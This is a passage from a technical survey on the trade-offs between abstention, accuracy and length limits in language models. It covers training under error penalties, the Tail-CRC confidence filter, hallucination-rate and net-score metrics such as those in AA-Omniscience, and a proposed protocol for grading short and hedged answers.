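With the penalty, a model scores higher on average by running out of tokens than by answering if the share of its submitted answers that are right is below Chow's threshold, λ/(1 + λ). A finished model should abstain in that case, but a model in training needs completed attempts to improve.

Chen and Li describe this with two equations. Let a be the probability that the model attempts an answer and q the probability that an attempt is right. They change at the rates

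da/dt = a(1 − a)((1 + λ)q − λ) and dq/dt = κ(1 + λ)aq(1 − q),

where κ is how fast the model learns to solve problems compared with how fast it learns whether to attempt them. Attempts become rarer while q is below λ/(1 + λ), and q rises more slowly as attempts become rarer.

With λ = 1, κ = 0.5 and an initial q of 20 percent, the model recovers only if it starts by attempting more than 36 percent of problems. If it starts at 25 percent, it eventually stops attempting problems, and q stalls at about 31 percent. If it starts at 50 percent, both q and the probability of an attempt rise toward 100 percent. Without a penalty, the model always recovers. Unlike the refusal collapse described in the section on training, this loss of attempts requires only a cap, not a way to abstain.

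At the 4,096-token cap, Qwen3-8B trained with a penalty of 1 got 29.4 percent of DAPO problems right and 10.2 percent wrong. Without the penalty, it got 41.4 percent right and 18.9 percent wrong. The penalized model ran out of tokens on 58.2 percent of problems, compared with 36.1 percent for the other model. Its net score at λ = 1 was 19.2, compared with 22.5, so it did worse even by the rule used to train it. But on Omni-MATH it did better by that rule, scoring 5.3 while the other model scored −1.0.

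This supports part of the theory, but truncation fell slightly during training with the penalty, from 64.9 to 62.7 percent, rather than increasing. Training without the penalty reduced it to 47.3 percent in one run, so the penalty seems to have slowed learning without causing a collapse. Chen and Li also trained a model with the same penalty and an explicit option to abstain, which it used on only 0.6 percent of DAPO problems. This model ran out of tokens less often than the first penalized model (on 44.8 percent of problems), but it gave many more wrong answers (18.2 percent) and only a few more right ones (33.4 percent). Abstaining earned the same reward as running out of tokens, so training gave the model no incentive to say "I don't know" instead.

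### How Tail-CRC scores an answer

After training, Tail-CRC needs a score that separates right answers from wrong ones. It uses each token's surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. Surprise is near 0 for a likely token and rises as the token becomes less likely.

Adding up the surprises makes long answers look more doubtful. Suppose a right answer with its explanation has 200 tokens with an average surprise of 0.1, and a wrong one has 40 tokens with an average of 0.3. The sums are 20 and 12, so the right answer looks more doubtful even though its tokens were more predictable on average. In one test with the smaller model Qwen3.5-4B, the sum had an AUROC of 0.111, which means it usually ranked wrong answers above right ones.

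Tail-CRC removes this effect by averaging the highest 10 percent of surprises in the text after the reasoning ends. For the 200-token answer, it averages the 20 highest. This limits the influence of one odd word, since raising a single surprise by 5 raises the score by at most 0.25. The system needs only one answer and its token probabilities.

Scoring the explanation as well as the final result helped. On Omni-MATH at the lower cap, it raised the AUROC from 0.628 to 0.756. But averaging all the surprises worked almost as well as averaging only the highest tenth. Each method did better in 18 of 36 settings, so most of the benefit comes from correcting for length. The highest tenth had a small advantage on long answers to DAPO problems.

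### Setting the cut-off with 300 problems

Tail-CRC sets the cut-off with conformal risk control. Suppose the developer wants wrong answers on at most 6.5 percent of all problems and has 300 problems with known answers:

1. The model answers each problem once under the cap that it will have in use.
2. The developer marks the answers and sorts the wrong ones by score, starting with the lowest surprise.
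3. The rule allows 18 wrong answers to pass, because (18 + 1)/301 is 6.3 percent, while (19 + 1)/301 is 6.6 percent and exceeds the target.
4. The cut-off is therefore the score of the 19th wrong answer. The system submits only complete answers with a lower score.

If there are fewer than 19 wrong answers, the system submits every complete answer. The target again applies only on average, so results on a particular test can exceed it.

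The table shows the percentages of right and wrong answers from Qwen3-8B with this target. The last two columns average two training runs. "4K" and "8K" mean caps of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens.

| Problems and cap | No forcing: right / wrong | Budget forcing | Forcing and training | Tail-CRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO, 4K | 7.6 / 0.4 | 28.6 / 10.6 | 41.4 / 18.9 | 33.9 / 7.1 |
| DAPO, 8K | 35.4 / 0.8 | 53.2 / 14.6 | 57.5 / 26.4 | 39.1 / 5.9 |
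| Omni-MATH, 4K | 10.0 / 1.7 | 22.7 / 18.7 | 29.3 / 30.3 | 16.7 / 5.8 |
| Omni-MATH, 8K | 17.7 / 5.0 | 31.0 / 31.3 | 38.8 / 41.8 | 18.0 / 6.5 |

Filtering met the target on Omni-MATH but removed many right answers. Per 100 problems, it withheld 12.6 right answers and 24.5 wrong ones at 4K, and 20.8 right and 35.3 wrong at 8K. Filtering is worthwhile if the error penalty is above about 0.5 at 4K and 0.6 at 8K. About a quarter of the answers that passed were wrong, because the target applies to all problems and the system answered fewer than 25 percent of them.

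At 8K on Omni-MATH, the original model without forcing did about as well as the full method, with almost as many problems right (17.7 percent) and slightly fewer wrong (5.0 percent). The cap seems to screen out some wrong answers, since the model tends to finish the problems it can solve and run out of tokens on the others. An operator who wants few errors and can allow the larger cap may not need to force answers. Tail-CRC helps mainly at tighter caps, though at 4K on Omni-MATH, the untrained model with budget forcing and the same filter had a net score only 0.17 points lower.

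### Moving the cut-off to other problems

A cut-off calibrated on one set of problems can fail on another. Qwen3.5-4B made so few errors on DAPO that the cut-off let every complete answer through. With the same cut-off on Omni-MATH, the model got 9.8 percent of problems wrong at 4K and 12.8 percent at 8K, above the 6.5 percent target. Recalibrating on 300 Omni-MATH problems lowered these error rates to 3.7 and 5.8 percent, but right answers also fell, from 25.3 to 17.8 percent at 4K and from 30.5 to 24.3 percent at 8K.

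The ability to work within a cap transferred better. The mathematics training also raised the share of correct programs Qwen3-8B wrote, by 7.2 percentage points at 4K and 4.5 at 8K compared with budget forcing alone. At 8K, a cut-off calibrated on programming problems reduced wrong programs from 11.8 to 4.8 percent and correct ones from 62.8 to 54.7 percent. It removed slightly more correct programs than wrong ones, so it was worthwhile only at an error penalty above about 1.2.

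Recalibration requires no retraining, and Chen and Li estimate that generating 300 answers with Qwen3-8B at 4K costs $0.73. Getting reliable labels is harder, since software can check a number or run a program but may not be able to judge an open-ended answer.

### Do these results apply to short factual answers?

Results from mathematics problems apply only in part to factual questions. Reasoning can solve an equation, but it usually can't produce a birthday that the model never learned. A larger token budget may therefore yield fewer additional right answers on factual questions than on mathematics problems, and might still make the model more confident. Similarly, RLEC followed accuracy targets much better on mathematics than on short factual questions.

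The length correction also matters less. For an answer of up to ten tokens, the highest 10 percent is a single token, so Tail-CRC's score is the surprise of the least likely token. This is the same signal as the lowest token probability, which did fairly well on mathematics problems in the tests by Yang and colleagues. Nobody has shown that it works as well for dates or names after long reasoning.

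Budget forcing should be easier to use with short answers, because they take up little of the token cap. With a cap of 500 tokens, reserving 20 for the answer leaves 480 for reasoning. But the forced reply must allow abstention. Wang and colleagues force an answer by adding a "Final Answer" heading and opening a box for the result, which the model then has to fill. For factual questions, the prompt should say that the model can fill it with "I don't know".

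If the response is still empty, software can show "I don't know" without using more tokens. The operator should still record the empty response as truncation.

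## How should coverage, brevity and error be measured together?

Accuracy alone cannot show whether a system that answers half of its questions is better than one that answers all of them. Length limits complicate the comparison because a system can meet them by abstaining more often or by dropping its hedges, and a score that reflects the added abstentions may not reflect the missing hedges.

### Four summary measures

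Researchers mainly use four measures to sum up how a system trades coverage against error.

| Measure | What it reports | What it requires | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the risk-coverage curve | Average selective risk over all levels of coverage | A confidence score for every answer | Performance at the coverage the operator will use |
| Coverage at a fixed error rate | The largest share of questions the system can answer while selective risk stays within a target | A confidence score and a target | How uncertain the measured error rate is |
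| Net score | Right answers minus λ times wrong ones | A value for λ | The mix of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions |
| Calibration error | The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy | A probability for every answer | Whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones |

The area under the curve depends heavily on a system's most confident answers. Suppose a system answers four questions and gets one wrong. If the wrong answer has the lowest confidence, selective risk is 0 at 25, 50 and 75 percent coverage and 25 percent at full coverage, averaging 6 percent. If it has the highest confidence, the four risks are 100, 50, 33 and 25 percent, averaging 52 percent. A heavy penalty for confident errors is often useful, but an operator who needs at least 75 percent coverage will never use the coverage levels where the two cases differ most. The measure also can't describe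 a system that abstains without giving a confidence score, because it has only one point on the curve.

Coverage at a fixed error rate is easier to act on, but small tests make it unreliable. A system that answers 50 questions and gets five wrong meets a 10 percent target, yet the 95 percent confidence interval for its true error rate runs from about 3 to 22 percent. Choosing the threshold on the same questions used to measure coverage also makes the result look better than it is.

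Researchers usually calculate calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence, then averaging the gaps between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. Wide groups can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a model is right 80 percent of the time when it states 60 percent confidence, and 60 percent of the time when it states 80 percent confidence. Both gaps are 20 points. But if one group contains equal numbers of these answers, its average confidence and accuracy are both 70 percent, so the measured error is 0. The calculation also usually leaves out questions on which the model abstains.

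### One hundred questions, three systems

The net score needs no confidence numbers, so it can compare any systems whose answers someone can mark. Suppose systems A, B and C get the same 100 questions.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 52 | 45 |
| Wrong | 40 | 18 | 5 |
| Abstained | 0 | 30 | 50 |
| Selective risk | 40% | 26% | 10% |
| Net score at λ = 0.25 | **50** | 47.5 | 43.75 |
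| Net score at λ = 1 | 20 | 34 | **40** |
| Net score at λ = 3 | −60 | −2 | **30** |

System A ranks first when a wrong answer loses a quarter of a point, and C ranks first when it loses one point or three. B ranks first only if the penalty, λ, is between about 0.36 and 0.54. If a benchmark uses a single penalty, the choice of that penalty therefore determines much of the ranking.

The three could even be the same model with three confidence thresholds. Moving from A to B would then withhold 30 answers, 8 of them right (27 percent), and moving from B to C would withhold another 20, 7 of them right (35 percent). Chow's rule gives these thresholds for λ = 0.36 and λ = 0.54. In that case, the table would rank thresholds rather than models. To learn whether one model has more knowledge than another, or is better at detecting its own errors, researchers have to compare them at the same coverage,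 as Zhang, Wang and colleagues did with TruthRL.

A hundred questions are also too few to separate B from C. At λ = 1, B's net score has a standard error of about 8 points and C's about 6, so a gap of 6 could easily be due to chance. At λ = 3, each wrong answer moves the score further, which raises the standard errors to about 15 and 9, so tests with high penalties need more questions.

### Why scoring only accuracy rewards guessing

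Most benchmarks report accuracy, which is the net score at λ = 0. By that measure A is the best of the three, although it gives eight times as many wrong answers as C. Kalai and colleagues argue that such scoring is one reason language models still hallucinate. With no penalty for errors, guessing never lowers a model's score. A model that guesses the birthdays of 1,000 strangers will get about three right and score slightly higher than one that always answers "I don't know". Developers who choose or train models by these scores will end up with models that guess.

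Kalai and colleagues argue that models will never reach 100 percent accuracy, because some real questions are unanswerable whatever a model's size or reasoning ability. They argue that hallucinations are still avoidable, since a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

One proposal is for benchmarks to openly penalize wrong answers. United Nations University's *Why AI keeps making up facts* compares this to older versions of the SAT, a US college entrance exam that deducted points for wrong answers, and adds that developers could apply it to existing benchmarks immediately. A scoring rule stated in the prompt is called an open rubric, such as "Answer only if you are more than 75 percent confident. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and 'I don't know' earns 0." The same questions can then test a model at several confidence thresholds.

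A rubric that states the penalty for errors is fairer than one that hides it, because a system can't set a sensible threshold for answering without that information. But the score then depends on how well the model follows the rubric as well as on its knowledge. Models mostly failed to adjust to the penalties that Wang, Zhou and colleagues announced, while GPT-4o did adjust to a confidence threshold set by Kumaran and colleagues, so a rubric should probably state both the penalty and the threshold.

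To find the cause of a low score, a tester can rerun the questions and apply Chow's rule to the model's stated confidence, as Wang and colleagues did. If this raises the score, the stated confidence contained useful information that the model's original responses did not reflect. If the score stays below 0, the stated confidence is too poor to use.

### The "hallucination rate" in AA-Omniscience

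Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer in its benchmark of factual knowledge. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Every question calls for a short, exact answer, such as a date, name or number. The models cannot search, and the prompt tells them to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. The prompt as described omits the size of the penalty, so the rubric is only partly open.

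Another language model sorts the replies into four classes. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain of the value counts as not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of replies in these four classes, then

net score = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

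and

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a).

The less specific answer "25" earns nothing and loses nothing, just like an abstention. None of the four classes records a hedge.

The hallucination rate is the share of questions answered wrongly among those the model did not get right. It differs from both selective risk and the share of all questions answered wrongly. In the worked example, the rate is 100 percent for A, 37.5 percent for B and 9 percent for C.

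The current version has 3,000 questions. On the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has both the highest accuracy, 79 percent, and the highest net score, 67. The difference between the two means that it answers about 12 percent of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is about 57 percent, because those wrong answers are measured against the 21 percent of questions it doesn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort has the lowest hallucination rate, 4 percent, followed by Gemini 4 Argon, also at 4 percent, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy, after Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

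The small LFM3 would rank far above the model with the best net score if models were ranked by hallucination rate alone. An earlier leaderboard from Artificial Analysis ranked an even smaller model, MiniCPM5-1B, first, with a rate of 1 percent. A program that replies "I don't know" to every question would have a rate of 0, the best possible.

Even when a hallucination rate accounts for abstention, it can get worse as a system gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Suppose the rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers and abstentions. One system gets 60 questions right and 20 wrong and abstains on 20, while another gets 80 right and 12 wrong and abstains on 8. The second system scores higher whatever the penalty for wrong answers, but its hallucination rate is 60 percent (12/20), compared with 50 percent (20/40) for the first.

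The real figures show a similar pattern. Jackson and colleagues reported an accuracy of 16 percent and a hallucination rate of 26 percent for Claude 4.5 Haiku, so it answered about 22 percent of the questions wrongly. Fable 5.2 has more than twice that hallucination rate but gives only about half as many wrong answers per 100 questions. Its question set was also harder, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy.

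The net score also has a flaw, because a model can rank well by abstaining on every question. Such a model would score 0, which in 2025 would have placed it fourth among the 36 models tested, since only three scored above 0. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge the problem but consider it rare in practice, because even the most cautious model attempted 42 percent of the questions.

Developers also use the same name for different measures. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate had fallen from 92 percent for its predecessor to 51 percent. OpenAI first gave Astra a rate of 4.2 percent in its announcement, then changed it to 2 percent later that day (Fortune, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, 2026). These numbers need not conflict. If a system gets 96 of 100 questions right, gets 2 wrong and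 abstains on 2, it answers 2 percent of all questions wrongly but has a hallucination rate of 50 percent by the definition in AA-Omniscience. The questions may also differ, so a reader needs the counts behind each rate.

Combining accuracy and the hallucination rate does not solve the problem either. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy a weight of 10 percent in the company's overall index and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5 percent. With Fable 5.2's rounded figures, replacing one abstention in every 100 questions with a right answer would add 0.10 points for accuracy but subtract 0.14 points by raising the hallucination rate from 57 to 60 percent (12/20). The index would therefore fall slightly even though the model answered one more question correctly. The net score would rise by a point, so it is the better basis for ranking.

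### A protocol for testing length limits

None of these measures includes length. The protocol below draws on the methods and problems described so far, but no study cited here ran all of it.

1. **Use the same questions at several caps.** For example, ask each question with no limit, with a limit of ten words and with a limit of three. Test requested brevity, hard stops, closed formats and total token caps separately, since they affect hedges in different ways.
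2. **Include unanswerable questions and score them separately.** Pair them with answerable questions in similar wording, so that a model can't recognize them by their style.
3. **State the penalty.** Use the same rubric at every cap, with at least a low and a high value of λ.
4. **Count every outcome.** Record right, wrong, abstained and truncated replies, and count hedged answers apart from unhedged ones.
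5. **Compare systems at equal length.** Measure how long the replies actually are, and count reasoning tokens as well as visible ones.

Separate scores for unanswerable questions matter because the share of these questions in a test can decide which system wins. In the worked example, A beats C at λ = 0.25. If the test gains 100 unanswerable questions, and A answers all of them while C answers 10, A's total falls from 50 to 25 and C's from 43.75 to 41.25, so C wins. A test designer could produce either result by choosing how many unanswerable questions to include.

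When a model must choose from fixed options, the test also needs an option to decline and a check that the order of the options doesn't affect the choice. Artificial Analysis' *Decision Index v2.1* includes multiple-choice questions with an option to decline, and separately tests whether a model's decision stays the same when the options are reordered or reworded.

The next table uses invented results for system B to show what we can learn from the separate counts. With no limit, system B gets 52 questions right and 18 wrong.

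| | No limit | Ten words | Three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, no hedge | 40 | 50 | 48 |
| Right, hedged | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| Wrong, no hedge | 10 | 17 | 20 |
| Wrong, hedged | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Abstained | 30 | 30 | 22 |
| Truncated | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Net score at λ = 3, using hedged answers | −2 | −2 | −12 |
| Net score at λ = 3, ignoring hedged answers | 10 | −1 | −12 |

A ten-word limit leaves coverage, selective risk and the usual net score unchanged, but the system no longer hedges seven of its wrong answers. A reader who ignores every hedged answer would score 10 points with no limit and −1 with the limit. Reporting the net score with and without the hedged answers therefore measures the value of the hedges, without having to assign a probability to "possibly".

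With a three-word limit, the system abstained on 22 questions, down from 30, and gave more wrong answers. Counting truncated replies as abstentions would give 32 abstentions and make the system seem slightly more cautious than before.

Leaving out truncated replies is no better, because the hardest questions may be the ones whose replies exceed the limit. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, tested five open models on 791,060 little-known facts from Arabic Wikipedia, in Arabic and English, with eight attempts per question. They excluded a record if fewer than half of its attempts were valid. When they let Gemma 4 12B reason for up to 3,000 tokens, this rule removed 7.2 percent of the records in Arabic and 8.0 percent in English, mostly because the model was cut off in the middle of its reasoning. They note that the exclusion understates the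 share of wasted reasoning.

Systems given the same length limit may still write replies of different lengths, as Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's results with a 50-word limit showed. If one system scores higher with longer replies, part of its advantage may come from the extra words. A tester can plot each system's net score against its actual average length and compare the curves at the same length. Reasoning models can use more tokens for reasoning than for the visible answer, so they also need a plot against total tokens. The AA-Omniscience leaderboard does something close to this by showing the cost per question, broken down into reasoning tokens, answer tokens and other items.

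Running the same questions at every length cap also lets the tester see how each reply changes from one cap to the next, such as when a right answer becomes an abstention or a hedged answer loses its hedge. Totals can miss these changes because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

### Grading long, short and hedged replies

A protocol like this depends on accurate grading, and language models used as judges tend to favor long answers. A tester should therefore review a sample of judgments by hand at each length cap, as Phare did for concise and neutral prompts. The samples should be larger than Phare's if the expected differences are small.

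Some benchmarks adjust the score for length instead. Artificial Analysis reports length-adjusted scores for HealthBench, in which a language model grades replies in health conversations against lists of criteria. An adjustment can offset the average advantage of long replies, but it penalizes necessary detail as much as padding. For short factual questions, comparing each reply with a reference answer is usually better than asking a judge which reply is best.

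A scoring rule can also penalize brevity by treating missing facts as errors. In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) ask models for overviews of about 200 words that include three specific facts, such as a person's occupation, birthplace and children. Each correct fact earns a point, and a wrong or missing fact earns none. A reply that gives two facts and leaves out a doubtful third therefore scores the same as a reply that invents it. Abstaining completely earns one point, so answering raises the expected score only if the expected number of correct facts is above one. A test of length limits should count omitted facts separately, because a good short reply may leave out doubtful facts.

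Matching replies to a reference answer keeps a judge's preferences out of the score, but it misses some right answers. Aijaz and colleagues ignored differences in spelling, compared dates part by part, and refused to credit an answer that already appeared in the question. They also needed lists of alternative names, which raised the number of facts a model was credited with knowing from 6 to 30 in a pilot with 200 English questions. Even so, when two language models regraded at least 1,000 samples from each set of results, the matching program's estimated error rate was 4.6 to 13.4 percent. Most of the errors were right answers that the program had rejected.

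High agreement between graders can be misleading when most cases have the same label. In a separate check of whether Wikipedia supported the facts, Aijaz and colleagues found that judges agreed in 92.8 percent of cases. But Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.62. The same problem would arise when testing a system that rarely abstains, because a grader that never recognized an abstention would still agree with a human most of the time.

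Evaluations need a separate rule for scoring hedged answers. Aijaz and colleagues, who count replies such as "I don't know" as hedges, never scored a hedged answer as right, even if it contained the correct fact. They then checked how often this rule had hidden a right answer. In the group of results with the most hedging, it had done so for at most 0.21 percent of the facts they had labeled as unknown to the model. In the other groups, the figure was at most 0.004 percent. The rule therefore had almost no effect on their main finding that each model lacked 67 to 93 percent of the facts.

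That reassurance applies to obscure facts, where a hedged guess is seldom right. On easier questions, the same rule could seriously distort the scores. In the invented results for system B, 12 of the 20 hedged answers were right when there was no length limit, and the rule would count all 12 as wrong. It would also make short limits look beneficial, because a model that dropped the hedge from a correct answer would then get credit for it. The share of hedged answers that are right is worth auditing at each limit.

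Software often finds hedges with a word list, which works poorly on short replies. A case-insensitive search for "may" will flag the date "15 May" as uncertain. Word lists also miss unusual phrases, and each language needs its own list. Aijaz and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 hedged on 51.5 percent of the Arabic questions it could not answer but only 5.0 percent of the English ones, and all five models hedged more in Arabic. The models may well behave differently in the two languages, but a detector that recognizes Arabic hedges more reliably would also make every model appear to hedge more in Arabic. Agreement among the models therefore can't distinguish between these explanations.

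A language model can replace the word list, though it makes mistakes too. *KGHaluBench* uses a small model to identify abstentions, then a similarity check to separate overviews of the right subject from overviews of something else. Together, these two steps agreed with human judgments 79 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for the later check of individual facts. For short replies, the simplest solution is to have the system mark doubt with a fixed code, which software can recognize without interpreting the wording.

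Grading errors matter more as the penalty rises, because marking a right answer as wrong lowers the net score by 1 + λ points. If a grader rejects 10 percent of the right answers in the worked example, A loses 24 points and C loses 18 at λ = 3. Selective risk changes much more for C, the careful system. Its measured risk almost doubles from 10 to 19 percent, while A's rises only from 40 to 46. A person who can check only some of the grades should therefore start with the answers marked wrong.
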